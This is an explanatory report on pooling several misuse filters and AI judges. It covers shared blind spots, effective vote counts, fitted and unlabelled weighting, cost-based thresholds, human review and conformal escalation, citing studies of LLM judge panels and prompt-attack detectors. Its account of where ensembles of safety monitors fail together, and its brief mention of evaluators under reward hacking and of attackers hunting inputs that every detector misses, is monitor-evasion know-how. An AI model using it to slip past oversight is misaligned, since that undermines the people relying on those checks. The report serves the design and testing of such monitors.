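*Decision System Engineering* gives the example of twelve evaluators whose biases have a correlation of 0.9. Averaging their opinions reduces bias only as much as averaging 1.1 independent evaluators would, but it still cuts random noise to 0.29 of a single evaluator's. The average therefore looks precise but is nearly as biased as one evaluator.

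The effective number is a useful warning, but it doesn't give the probability that a flagged message is misuse. In the example with the blind spot, the correlation between two filters' errors on harmless messages is only 0.19, which gives 2.2 effective votes out of three. If the company used 2.2 as the extremizing factor for pooled log odds, it would calculate an 84% probability of misuse after three flags, twice the true figure. An average over pairs is a poor guide to how often all the detectors fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found the same problem in a study of 67 models. On open-ended questions in mathematics, coding and science, all the models were wrong together 2.5 to 8.3 times as often as estimates from pairwise correlations predicted.

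### Nine models worth two votes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured the effective number of votes for nine language models from seven developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. In the main test, each model read a short text and a statement and decided whether the text implied the statement, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each of the 1,000 items, and Kohli took their most common answer as correct.

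The models' errors had a mean correlation of 0.391, so the nine models were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. The first five alone were equivalent to 1.96. All nine were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent.

All nine models on the panel agreed on 319 items and were right on 90.9% of them. If their errors had been independent, they would have been right on about 99.99%. Unanimous answers were still more reliable than split ones, because the majority was right on only 63.1% of the other 681 items.

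Kohli repeated the test on two other sets of language problems and on RewardBench, where the models chose the better of two chatbot answers. The table compares the panel's majority vote with the best single model and with a simulation in which the same models make mistakes independently.

| Test | Effective votes | Panel | Best single model | Panel if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (main test) | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
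| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The panel barely beat the best model on the main test and lost to it on the other three tests. But a company can identify its best model only if it has labelled items. Methods that weight the models differently closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and the simulation, apart from one unstable method.

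Changing the wording of the prompt or the order of the labels hardly affected the result. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation and cut the effective number to 1.94. Using models from different developers didn't help much either. Pairs from the same developer had a correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for other pairs, and the three most correlated pairs all came from different developers. When Kohli kept only the best model from each of the seven developers, the effective number fell to 1.93.

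Three of the four tests concern relations between short texts, a very different task from detecting misuse or malware. Treating the most common human answer as correct also causes problems on ambiguous items, where a model marked wrong may share a minority reading. But ambiguity can't explain most of the result, because the effective number was only 2.67 on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, and RewardBench has fixed answers. The models also predate the current generation, so a company should measure its own panel before relying on the figure of 2.2.

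### How widely models share errors

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models. On one public leaderboard, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choice. On another, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected from random choice. Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more similar errors. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies, so more accurate detectors may not be more independent.

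The 60% doesn't carry over directly to flags and clears. With only two possible answers, two wrong detectors always agree, so the useful measure is how often both are wrong. In a simulation by Kim and colleagues that is closer to the company's case, up to 20 employers each used a randomly chosen language model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 employers, about 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3% if the rankings had been random and independent. Some of those applicants were presumably a poor fit for the job, so shared errors explain only part of the difference.

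Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, looked directly at how often two models accept the same false claim. For two checkers with error rates p₁ and p₂ on false claims and an error correlation ρ:

**rate of shared errors = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))**

The first term is what independence predicts, and the second is the covariance. The researchers used probes to read the internal states of 15 models from five families on five datasets. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared errors fell only from 9.8% of false claims to 8.9%. With another type, shared errors rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

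Probes also shared fewer errors than the models' own text answers (9.1% compared with 13.3%), but only because the probes were more accurate. Their errors were no less correlated. When one probe was wrong, a second, less accurate probe disagreed with it only about 40% of the time.

The formula shows why accuracy can matter more than variety. In the blind-spot example, two filters both wrongly flag 1.16% of harmless messages. If the company replaced one of them with a completely independent filter that wrongly flagged 25% of harmless messages, that rate would rise to 1.25%.

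Asking one model the same question several times adds even less. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) found correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between repeated answers from Qwen models on one test. At a correlation of 0.95, five answers are worth only 1.04 independent votes. Predictions that assumed independence were typically off by 8 to 9 percentage points, while those that allowed for the correlation were off by less than one. The researchers recommend reporting the correlation along with the number of votes.

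A model's consistency can also be misleading. In Ding (2026), *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, GPT-4.1 answered hard science questions 50 times each. For 77% of the questions, it gave the same answer at least 40 times, and 48% of those consistent answers were wrong. Some of these errors also appeared in models from Anthropic.

### When unanimity fails

A system that acts only when every detector agrees depends heavily on the detectors' independence. Rhodes (2026), in *Not Self-Decidable*, tested such a system on rules for AI agents. Four models from three developers classified individual conditions from these rules as either checkable by ordinary code or requiring judgment. Code can check whether a firm sent a notice within three days, for example, but not whether the notice was adequate. The system accepted a condition as checkable only if all four models agreed that it was.

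This worked well on artificial examples, where 99.2% of the accepted conditions were checkable, and on financial rules and the EU's AI Act, where 97.0% were. On a set of operating rules for an AI agent, only 83% were. About two thirds of all conditions were checkable in both the legal texts and the agent's rules, so the base rate doesn't explain the drop. The models' errors rarely coincided on the legal texts, because some models called too many conditions checkable and others too few. All four called too many checkable on the agent's rules, which looked mechanical because they named data fields such as "customer_consent_logged". The exact percentages are uncertain because the agent's set had only 73 conditions and an AI model supplied the correct labels for both real sets.

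#### The paradox of unanimity

Past a certain point, more agreement can make a conclusion less likely to be true. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with a police line-up. In an unbiased line-up, each witness picks the suspect 52% of the time if the suspect is guilty and 13% of the time if the suspect is innocent. But there is a 1% chance that the line-up is biased, perhaps because the suspect stands out, in which case each witness picks the suspect 90% of the time regardless of guilt.

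If a suspect was equally likely to be guilty or innocent beforehand, the probability of guilt is about 94% after three witnesses unanimously identify the suspect. With ten, it falls to about 59%, and no number of unanimous witnesses can raise it to 95%. Ten witnesses who are each right about half the time would hardly ever all agree, so their unanimity suggests that the line-up was biased. Gunn and colleagues note that under ancient Jewish law, a court had to acquit a defendant it unanimously found guilty of a capital crime.

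The same thing happens in the reference example if the company adds more filters with the same error rates and the same blind spot:

| Filters, all flagging | Probability of misuse, independent errors | Probability of misuse, shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 15% |
| 2 | 77% | 41% |
| 3 | 98% | 42% |
| 5 | 99.99% | 37% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 26% |

The ten filters would unanimously flag only 35 of the 100 cases of misuse, but all 99 homework questions. With a large panel, one or two filters clearing a message can therefore make it more likely that the message is misuse, because all the filters would have flagged a message in their shared blind spot.

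### Reducing and measuring shared errors

Detectors that use different evidence are less likely to make the same mistakes. A fourth filter that reads the same message will probably misjudge the same homework question, while a check of the user's earlier conversations might show that the user is a student. In the sheep study, the DNA test showed no clear tendency to miss the same animals as the blood tests, although it shared some of their false positives. Rhodes changed the method instead of the input. After the four models agree that code can check a condition, the system writes the code and tests whether it responds correctly when the data change. This test rejected most of the conditions that the models had wrongly accepted, but also some good ones.

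The company should then measure how often its filters fail together. The filters' outputs alone can't show this, because a shared error looks the same as a correct consensus. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) proves that, without an outside reference or further assumptions, judges' scores can't reveal an error they all share. Another AI model is a poor reference if it misses the same errors. When Rhodes used an AI model to check the code, the model's agreement with the code rose from 30% to 77% across groups of conditions, while the share of conditions that were actually checkable stayed the same.

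Contradictions can expose some shared errors without labels. Gorbett and colleagues asked models about pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". If two models accept both claims, they share an error. After correcting for a tendency to answer "yes", the researchers found between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in the models' text answers with this method. It can't find errors in which both models consistently choose the false claim.

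The company can also count the messages that get three flags. If the filters' errors were independent, there would be 74 in 10,000, but with the blind spot there would be about 172. Each filter catches 90 cases of misuse, so at least 82 of the 172 must be harmless. Reviewers can read all 172 to see what the harmless ones have in common. Opponents look for inputs on which every detector fails, so ordinary traffic gives a low estimate of how dependent the errors are when someone is trying to evade the detectors.

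Until it has such measurements, the company should limit how much a unanimous flag can raise its confidence. The likelihood ratio of a unanimous flag is the share of misuse that every filter flags, divided by the share of harmless messages that every filter flags. If a share b of harmless messages triggers every filter, the ratio cannot exceed 1/b, however many filters there are. If b is 1%, the limit is 100, so at the company's base rate the probability of misuse after a unanimous flag is at most about 50%.

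The number of labelled messages sets a similar limit. Suppose reviewers check 1,000 random harmless messages and find none with three flags. The true share could still be as high as 0.3%, the 95% upper confidence limit. Since all three filters flag 72.9% of misuse, the likelihood ratio might be only 243, and the company could then justify a probability of misuse of at most about 71% for a message with three flags. To justify a 95% probability, it would need about 7,700 harmless messages, none with three flags.

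## Learning how much weight each detector deserves

Counting flags and taking a plain average give every filter the same weight, even if one is far more accurate than the others or two are near copies. A company with labelled messages can fit the weights to past results instead. Without labels, it can try to infer the weights from how the filters agree and disagree, but this is riskier.

### Fitting weights to labelled messages

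The usual method is stacking, which means training a small second model on the detectors' outputs. The simplest choice is logistic regression:

**log odds of misuse = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃**

Each x is one filter's output, either its score in log odds or 1 if it flags the message and 0 if it clears it. A computer finds the constant b and the weights w that give the lowest log loss on the labelled messages. As with calibration, these must be messages that were not used to build the filters.

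In the reference example, with independent errors, each flag gets a weight of ln(18 / 0.105), or about 5.1. Two flags and a clear then give a 26% probability of misuse, as before. If the second filter were an exact copy of the first, multiplying likelihood ratios would count the same evidence twice. The regression would avoid this because the two filters would always flag together, so their weights would add up to 5.1 instead of 10.3.

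The regression can only partly correct for a shared blind spot. Suppose again that all three filters wrongly flag the same 1% of harmless messages. Fitted to all 10,000 messages, the regression lowers the weight of each flag from 5.1 to about 2.5:

| Flags | Actual share of misuse | Regression's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 42% | 49% |
| 2 | 35% | 7% |
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| 0 | 0.001% | 0.05% |

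The estimate for three flags is much more accurate than the 98% we would get by assuming the detectors are independent, but the estimate for two flags is much too low. The formula has to give every extra flag the same weight, although here the second flag adds a lot and the third adds almost nothing.

*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) uses a model that links detectors in pairs. In this model, a weighted sum is the best possible rule if the links are equally strong on bad and harmless items. If their strength differs between the two, as it does with a blind spot that affects only harmless messages, the best rule also needs a term for each pair of detectors that flag together. Adding those terms to the regression makes its estimates for two and three flags almost exactly match the actual shares.

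#### How many labels the weights need

A common rule of thumb is to have at least ten cases of misuse for each fitted weight. Three weights would therefore need 30 cases, which would take about 3,000 random messages to find if 1% of messages are misuse. Adding a weight for each pair of filters would double the number of weights for three filters, from three to six, and would add 45 weights for ten filters.

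Thirty cases of misuse are still very few, because a filter with 90% sensitivity misses about three of them and its weight depends heavily on that small number. With 30 cases of misuse and 1,000 harmless messages, the 95% interval for a weight of 5.1 runs from about 3.9 to 6.4. With 100 cases, it runs from about 4.4 to 5.9. The company can add known cases of misuse to get enough, but it must then adjust the constant b to the real base rate.

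Fitted weights look better on the messages used to fit them than on others, because they also pick up chance patterns in those messages. The company therefore needs to test them on other messages. In five-fold validation, it divides the labelled messages into five parts, fits the weights on four and tests them on the fifth. It repeats this until it has tested on each part once, then averages the results.

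### A mixture of judges in Singapore

GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, tested fitted weights for detecting attacks on public-service chatbots. For *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models*, Le, Goh and Tang (2026) collected 929 prompts. Of these, 770 were harmless messages from real traffic, including forceful instructions that resemble attacks. The other 159 were attacks written and refined by an automated system.

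The judges were five general-purpose language models with detailed instructions for recognising an attack. Each judge gave a verdict with high, medium or low confidence, and the researchers converted the verdict and confidence to a single score from 0 (confidently safe) to 1 (confidently an attack). A mixture's score was the weighted average of its judges' scores. The researchers tried a grid of weights and thresholds, kept the combination with the highest F1 and tested it by five-fold validation.

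F1, the measure used earlier to rank filters, runs here from 0 to 1:

**F1 = 2 × attacks caught / (2 × attacks caught + false alarms + attacks missed)**

At the standard threshold, GPT-5.1 caught 125 attacks, missed 34 and raised 3 false alarms, which gives an F1 of 250 / 287, or 0.871. F1 also depends on how common attacks are. If only 1% of prompts were attacks, the same judge's F1 would be about 0.72.

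| Judges in the mixture | Mixtures tested | Range of F1 | Beat their best smaller combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.843 to 0.880 | – |
| 2 | 10 | 0.835 to 0.896 | 4 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.837 to 0.901 | 2 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.867 to 0.899 | 0 |

The best set of three judges was GPT-5.1, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Every set of four did worse than the best triple within it. Le and colleagues suggest that extra judges add conflicting signals. Overfitting is another likely cause, because well-chosen weights could have almost eliminated a harmful judge's influence.

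A judge's own score was a poor predictor of how much it helped a mixture. Adding Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, the weakest of the five, to the two GPT models raised F1 by 0.0025, while adding the stronger Gemini 3 Flash lowered it by 0.0079.

These differences are tiny for a set with 159 attacks. Catching one more attack raises F1 by about 0.004, so the best triple's lead of 0.005 over the best pair amounts to one or two prompts, and its lead of 0.021 over the best single judge amounts to about six. The researchers also picked the best mixture after seeing the scores of all 25, which tends to favour one whose score was raised by luck. They acknowledge that the dataset is small. GovTech's live service uses Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite alone, which answers in about 1.5 seconds. A mixture takes at least as long as its slowest judge, and Claude Haiku 4.5 took almost six seconds.

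### Estimating weights without labels

In 1979, Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for estimating people's error rates when nobody knows the right answers. Researchers now use it for automated detectors too, including seizure detectors for newborns in *Ensemble learning using individual neonatal data for seizure detection* (2022). For the company's filters, it works like this:

1. Guess which messages are misuse, for example by majority vote.
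2. Treat the guess as the truth, and calculate the base rate and each filter's sensitivity and specificity.
3. Use those rates and Bayes' rule to give each message a new probability of misuse.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing. A message with a 68% probability now counts as 0.68 of a case of misuse and 0.32 of a harmless message.

Suppose the company has 2,000 unlabelled messages, half of them misuse. Filter A correctly classifies 90% of the misuse and 90% of the other messages. Filters B and C each correctly classify 70% of both groups, and the errors of all three filters are independent. The company knows only which filters flagged each message.

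| Filters that flag | Messages | Majority guess | Probability after one pass | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 450 | misuse | 99% | 98% |
| A and one other | 420 | misuse | 87% | 90% |
| B and C only | 130 | misuse | 68% | 38% |
| A only | 130 | harmless | 32% | 62% |
| B or C only | 420 | harmless | 13% | 10% |
| None | 450 | harmless | 1% | 2% |

The majority guess labels 1,000 messages as misuse. Filter A flagged 870 of them, so its estimated sensitivity is 87%. B and C each flagged 790, so theirs is 79%. Each filter's estimated specificity is the same as its sensitivity. If only B and C flag a message, the odds of misuse are (0.13 / 0.87) × (0.79 / 0.21)², or about 2.1, which is a probability of 68%.

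Filter A already looks better than B and C, so a "clear" verdict from A counts for more than a flag from either of them. Later passes widen the difference until the estimates settle at the true values, 90% for A and 70% for B and C. Although the method started from a majority vote, it now follows A's verdict even when B and C both disagree with it.

This matters for the question about network traffic, which two filters flagged and one cleared. With these filters and a base rate of 1%, the probability of misuse would be about 8% if A flagged it, but only 0.6% if A cleared it.

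The method has a second solution that fits the data equally well but reverses the labels, so that every "misuse" is harmless and every filter is usually wrong. Starting from a majority vote normally avoids this. *SkillAggregation* (2024) instead starts its version from random filter accuracies between 50% and 100%. The method can also stop at a solution that is better than similar ones but not the best overall, so the company should run it from several starting points.

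### Why three tests are the minimum

Medical researchers call this kind of model latent class analysis, because nobody directly observes which class (infected or healthy) a patient belongs to. They use it when no test is accurate enough to check the others against.

Lewis and Torgerson (2012), in *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals*, explain how many tests are needed to estimate error rates and the base rate from the test results alone. Three yes-or-no tests can produce eight patterns of results. Their shares must add up to 100%, so only seven can vary freely, which matches the number of unknowns: three sensitivities, three specificities and the base rate. Two tests give only three free shares for five unknowns, so many sets of error rates would fit the results equally well.

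In 1980, Siu Hui and Stephen Walter showed that two tests are enough if researchers use them in two populations with different base rates:

| Design | Free shares | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| Two tests, one population | 3 | 5 |
| Two tests, two populations | 6 | 6 |
| Three tests, one population | 7 | 7 |
| Four tests, one population | 15 | 9 |

The company could treat new and long-standing accounts as two populations. But the Hui-Walter model assumes that each test has the same sensitivity and specificity in both, and new accounts may attract different kinds of misuse. Lewis and Torgerson add that the model can perform very poorly if the two base rates are similar.

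All the designs in the table also assume conditional independence. Without that assumption, each pair of tests adds two unknown covariances, one for bad items and one for harmless items. Three tests in one population leave no free shares to estimate them. Four tests leave six, but their six pairs have 12 covariances. Mathevon and colleagues could allow for dependence in their sheep study partly because they divided the flocks into four groups by suspected infection rate, which gave them 28 free shares instead of seven.

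In *Diagnostic accuracy of three tests for Salmonella Typhi infection in adult patients*, Nganga and Mweu (2025) gave 376 patients in Nairobi three typhoid tests, then estimated the prevalence of infection and each test's sensitivity and specificity. A rapid antibody test came out best, with 95% sensitivity and 96% specificity. They assumed the tests' errors were independent because the tests had different targets. But two of the three, including the rapid test, detect antibodies to the same parts of the bacterium, and a past infection can trigger false positives in both. If the two share errors, the analysis probably overestimates their accuracy.

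#### What the hidden class means

The hidden class may differ from the one the researchers intended. Nusinovici, Madouasse and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluation of Two PCR Tests for Coxiella burnetii Detection in Dairy Cattle*, looked for the bacterium that causes Q fever in the milk and barn dust of 95 herds. When they assumed that the dust test's specificity was at least 95%, they estimated it at 96% and the share of infected herds at 72%. When they dropped that assumption, the estimated specificity fell to 72% and the share of infected herds to 62%, and the model fitted the data better.

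"Infected" had changed from meaning that the bacteria were present on the farm to meaning that at least one cow was shedding them in her milk. Similarly, a company's filters might reveal a class of messages that sound like hacking instead of a class of misuse.

Working without labels also takes far more data. In simulations for a cattle tuberculosis test, *Evaluating Diagnostic Tests With Near-Perfect Specificity* found that about 50,000 samples from two populations would be enough to estimate a sensitivity of 70% to within about five percentage points. About 320 animals known to be infected would give the same precision.

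A small set of human labels can help when there are only a few detectors. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) ran Dawid-Skene with only two language models, using 400 human-labelled items to set the starting estimates. A company can get more from the labels by keeping them fixed in every pass, so the method's estimates can't drift away from them.

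### When the filters err together

Dawid-Skene can fail badly if filters share their errors. If filter C in the 2,000-message example were a copy of B, the two would always agree and so decide every majority vote. The first pass would then estimate that B and C are 100% accurate. Filter A would agree with them on only 66% of messages, so the method would estimate its accuracy at 66%, although the true figure is 90%.

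Further passes change nothing. B and C flag 340 messages that A clears, and the method labels them all misuse, although 270 are harmless. The model fits the data perfectly, so checking its fit would not reveal the mistake.

Adding detectors does not necessarily help. Balasubramanian and colleagues prove that methods that assume judges are independent can keep misjudging a fixed share of items, however many judges are added and even if each is better than chance. In their example, the judges nearly always agree strongly on bad items, but sometimes on the wrong answer. A method that assumes independence treats this agreement as decisive. A better rule would treat strong agreement in either direction as a sign of a bad item.

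They also tested models that estimate how strongly each pair of judges tends to vote together. With six language models as judges and no labels, they classified online comments as toxic or not. An equal vote was right on 69% of comments, and weighting the votes as if the judges were independent raised accuracy to 72%. Allowing for links between judges raised it to 77%, and letting those links differ between toxic and harmless comments raised it to 79%.

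The gains were much smaller in the nine-model panel Kohli studied, where Dawid-Skene and weighting by accuracy closed at most 11% of the gap to independent judges. On the main test, Dawid-Skene scored 70.7%, lower than a simple majority vote at 72.0%. Weighting by accuracy reached only 72.2%, even though it used the correct answers to set the weights.

#### Modelling the shared causes

*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate the true answer from other things that influence several judges at once, such as the length of a text. It first measures how closely each pair of judges' scores move together after allowing for all the other judges. It then splits this pattern into direct links between a few judges and a small number of hidden factors that affect many of them. By default, it treats the factor with the strongest influence across the judges as the true answer.

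CARE has one version for continuous scores and another for distinct categories. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on three of the 12 datasets, using panels of 11 to 20 small language models.

| Method | Toxic comments | Safer of two answers | Preferred of two replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 69.1 | 69.8 | 62.6 |
| Dawid-Skene | 73.5 | 54.8 | 61.2 |
| CARE for scores | 77.8 | 69.0 | 54.3 |
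| CARE for categories | 74.9 | 73.1 | 69.5 |

On each of the three datasets, at least one version of CARE beat majority voting, but on the last the other version did much worse. A company without labels would not know which version to use. The largest improvement Zhao and colleagues report is a 26.8% reduction in error on a dataset of numerical ratings, also relative to majority voting. Compared with a plain average of the judges' scores there, the reduction is about 9%.

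Kohli argues that methods like CARE face the same limit as other weighting methods, because no formula can create an independent opinion that the panel lacks. But Kohli did not test CARE, and CARE's results on toxic comments suggest that a method can remove some shared errors. The main risk is that CARE chooses the wrong factor. If the company's filters all react strongly to security vocabulary, that reaction could be the strongest shared factor, and CARE would treat it as the measure of misuse. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human-rated items to choose the factor when this might happen.

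### Equal weights, fitted weights or one detector

Labels are often more useful for choosing detectors than for weighting all of them. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) combined 38 AI judges on 350 pairs of answers, using half of the pairs to set the weights and the other half to test them. An equal vote was right 70.4% of the time, and fitted weights for all 38 judges raised this to 73.9%. Weighting only the three judges that did best on the half used to set the weights raised it to 80.3%. The weights assumed that the judges made errors independently, so a large group of weaker judges with similar errors could still outvote the best ones.

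Equal weights are sensible if the company has fewer than about 30 labelled cases of misuse and no good evidence that one filter is much better than the rest. The company can still run Dawid-Skene to find filters that often disagree with the others, but people should read some of the disputed messages before it lowers any filter's weight.

A single filter is better if it is clearly more accurate and the others mostly repeat its mistakes. The company needs about 100 labelled cases of misuse to tell a sensitivity of 90% from one of 80% with any confidence. A single filter is also cheaper and faster, but an attacker has only one filter to get past.

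Fitting weights becomes worthwhile once the company has several hundred labelled cases of misuse and its filters fail on different messages. The company should compare the fitted weights with equal weights and with the best single filter, using messages that were not used for fitting, and adopt the fitted weights only if they beat both by more than a handful of messages. Like the calibration, the weights need refitting and retesting whenever a filter's version changes.

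## From a combined probability to a verdict, including "uncertain"

Suppose the company has measured its filters and estimates a 26% probability that the network question is misuse. The manager must still decide whether to suspend the account or leave it alone. The right choice depends on how much harm each mistake would do.

### Turning costs into a threshold

Let C_fp be the cost of a false alarm (suspending an innocent user) and C_fn the cost of a miss (leaving a misuser's account open). If the probability of misuse is p, suspending the account has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_fp, and leaving it alone has an expected cost of p × C_fn. Suspension is cheaper when the first figure is lower than the second, which gives this rule:

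**suspend if p > C_fp / (C_fp + C_fn)**

The threshold depends only on how bad one mistake is relative to the other. If both are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If a wrongful suspension is nine times as bad as a miss, the threshold is 90%. At a probability of 26%, the company should suspend the user who asked the network question only if it thinks a miss is at least about three times as bad as a wrongful suspension.

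Each action needs its own threshold. A warning does little harm to an innocent user, so the company can send one at a much lower probability than it would need for a suspension.

The company should decide for itself how bad each outcome is, because it answers for the decisions and knows what a suspension means for its users. It should also consult people who can speak for those users, since false alarms mostly harm innocent users, while the company's staff are more likely to notice the misses. The maker of a filter sells the same product to many customers without knowing how bad each outcome is for them or what their base rates are, so its default threshold is a guess about both. The maker can help by publishing error rates at several thresholds. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly says that developers have to evaluate systems that may decline to answer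 against users' values and the setting, as well as on technical measures.

### Adding human review

The company can also send a message to a human reviewer. If a review costs R and the reviewer is always right, the company has three options:

- **leave the account alone:** expected cost p × C_fn
- **review the message:** cost R
- **suspend the account:** expected cost (1 − p) × C_fp

Review has the lowest expected loss when p lies between R / C_fn and 1 − R / C_fp. Suppose the company considers a miss as bad as 20 reviews and a wrongful suspension as bad as 10. It should then review messages with p between 5% and 90%, suspend the account above 90% and do nothing below 5%. Without reviewers, it should suspend the account whenever p is above 33%.

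The table applies these thresholds to the reference example, first with independent errors and then with the blind spot that makes all three filters flag the same 1% of harmless messages.

| Flags | Probability, independent errors | Verdict | Probability, shared blind spot | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 98% | suspend | 42% | review |
| 2 | 26% | review | 35% | review |
| 1 | 0.2% | do nothing | 0.2% | do nothing |
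| 0 | 0.001% | do nothing | 0.001% | do nothing |

The network question goes to a reviewer in both cases. Reviewers would read 95 of the 10,000 messages if the detectors' errors were independent. With the blind spot, they would read 243, and the company would suspend nobody automatically. If the company wrongly assumed independence, it would suspend about 172 users, 100 of them innocent. With misses and wrongful suspensions weighted as above, that mistake would raise the total loss from the equivalent of about 300 reviews to about 1,120.

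Reviewers make mistakes, which narrows the range of probabilities where review is worthwhile. If they clear 10% of the misuse they read and suspend 2% of the innocent users, the range shrinks from 5–90% to about 7–75%.

Machine learning researchers call this third choice the reject option, because the system rejects the item instead of classifying it. C. K. Chow worked out the best rule for it in papers from 1957 and 1970. If both kinds of error carry the same loss C, and declining to answer carries a loss R, the system should decline when its more likely label has a probability below 1 − R / C.

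### Two models from breast screening

Radiologists have long used verdicts that combine a probability with an action. The American College of Radiology's BI-RADS system sorts mammograms into numbered categories. In its fifth edition, from 2013, the main ones are:

| Category | Meaning | Probability of cancer | Usual action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Incomplete | not given | more images or earlier ones for comparison |
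| 1 and 2 | Negative or benign | essentially 0% | routine screening |
| 3 | Probably benign | above 0%, up to 2% | follow-up after a short interval |
| 4 | Suspicious | above 2%, below 95% | biopsy |
| 5 | Highly suggestive of cancer | 95% or more | biopsy and planning for treatment |

Under the cost rule, a biopsy threshold of 2% would mean that missing a cancer is 49 times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. The real trade-off is less extreme, because a patient in category 3 returns for another examination within months.

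Category 4 covers a very wide range of probabilities because they all lead to the same action, a biopsy. Radiologists can divide it into 4A, 4B and 4C to show how worried they are. The company could likewise have no more main categories than actions it can take. Category 0 is also worth copying because it separates "we need better images" from "we see something suspicious".

The second model is double reading. In the United Kingdom and many other European countries, two readers examine each screening mammogram. If they disagree about whether to call the patient back, a third reader or a panel decides, a step called arbitration.

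Having a person decide whenever two filters disagree would be a poor use of the company's reviewers. In the reference example, two filters disagree on 959 messages, of which only 18 (1.9%) are misuse, below the 5% threshold for review. If a third filter checked these messages first, it would flag about 63, of which 16 would be misuse, and a person should review those 63. Reviewing only disagreements also misses any error that both filters make, because they agree on those messages.

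### Vote counts as risk tiers

In *HeteroGuard*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) use three small language models to judge whether a chatbot's reply is harmful, and turn the number of models that flag it into a level of risk. They suggest treating replies with no flags as low risk, logging those with one, sending those with two to a stronger check, and applying the strictest measures to those with three.

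They tested all 20 trios from a pool of six models on five chatbots' replies to 5,000 prompts. On average, the share of harmful replies rose with each additional flag, with the largest jump between one flag and two. The table shows the median performance of a two-flag majority across the 20 trios. The figures in its first column are approximations derived from the published results.

| Chatbot | Replies that were harmful | Majority flags that were right | Harmful replies caught | Harmless replies flagged |
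|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-9B-Chat | 8% | 52.5% | 43.6% | 3.5% |
| GLM-4-32B | 4% | 28.7% | 41.4% | 4.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 6% | 27.0% | 68.2% | 12.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 6% | 23.1% | 49.5% | 10.8% |
| phi-4 | 1% | 8.6% | 21.6% | 2.9% |

The same number of flags can therefore be much more reliable in one system than in another. For phi-4, whose base rate was close to the reference example's, fewer than one in ten majority flags was right. In the reference example, 58% are right, because its filters are much more sensitive and their errors are independent. A company that borrowed the tiers without checking how often each one is right could apply its strictest measures to mostly harmless messages.

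For four of the five chatbots, the typical trio also left at least half of the harmful replies in the lower tiers. Chen and colleagues describe the system as a way to decide what to inspect first, not as a complete safeguard. Mixing different models helped with the two GLM chatbots, but for Qwen3-14B, three copies of one Llama model produced fewer than half as many false alarms as the typical mixed trio. The correct labels came from a much larger AI model, which agreed with a second AI model on 99 of 100 sampled replies. Only nine of those replies were harmful according to either model, so the sample is weak evidence of how well the models recognise harm.

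### Escalation with a guarantee

The thresholds above work poorly if the company's probabilities are inaccurate. Conformal prediction avoids this problem by using labelled examples and any score that tends to separate the two groups. *Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) shows how it can give a yes-or-no verdict or decline to give one.

Suppose the company has 99 labelled cases of misuse and 999 labelled harmless messages. For a new message, it counts the misuse cases that scored the same or lower, and the harmless messages that scored the same or higher. It adds 1 to each count, then divides the misuse total by 100 and the harmless total by 1,000 (each group's size plus 1). This gives a p-value for each label, which is small if the message's score would be unusual for that group. The company rules out any label with a p-value of 5% or less.

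| New message | Misuse cases scoring as low | p-value for misuse | Harmless messages scoring as high | p-value for harmless | Labels left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3% | 79 | 8% | harmless |
| B | 7 | 8% | 59 | 6% | both |
| C | 20 | 21% | 29 | 3% | misuse |

Messages A and C get a verdict, while B goes to a reviewer because both labels remain plausible. If neither label remains plausible, the message is unlike the examples in both groups and should also go to a reviewer.

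The method guarantees that it will wrongly rule out "misuse" for at most about 5% of misuse messages, and "harmless" for at most about 5% of harmless ones. The company needs to calibrate the two groups separately. Otherwise, if 99% of messages are harmless, a system could satisfy a 95% guarantee by calling every message harmless, and it would miss all the misuse.

Even with separate groups, a "misuse" verdict could be wrong more than four times out of five if only 1% of messages are misuse.

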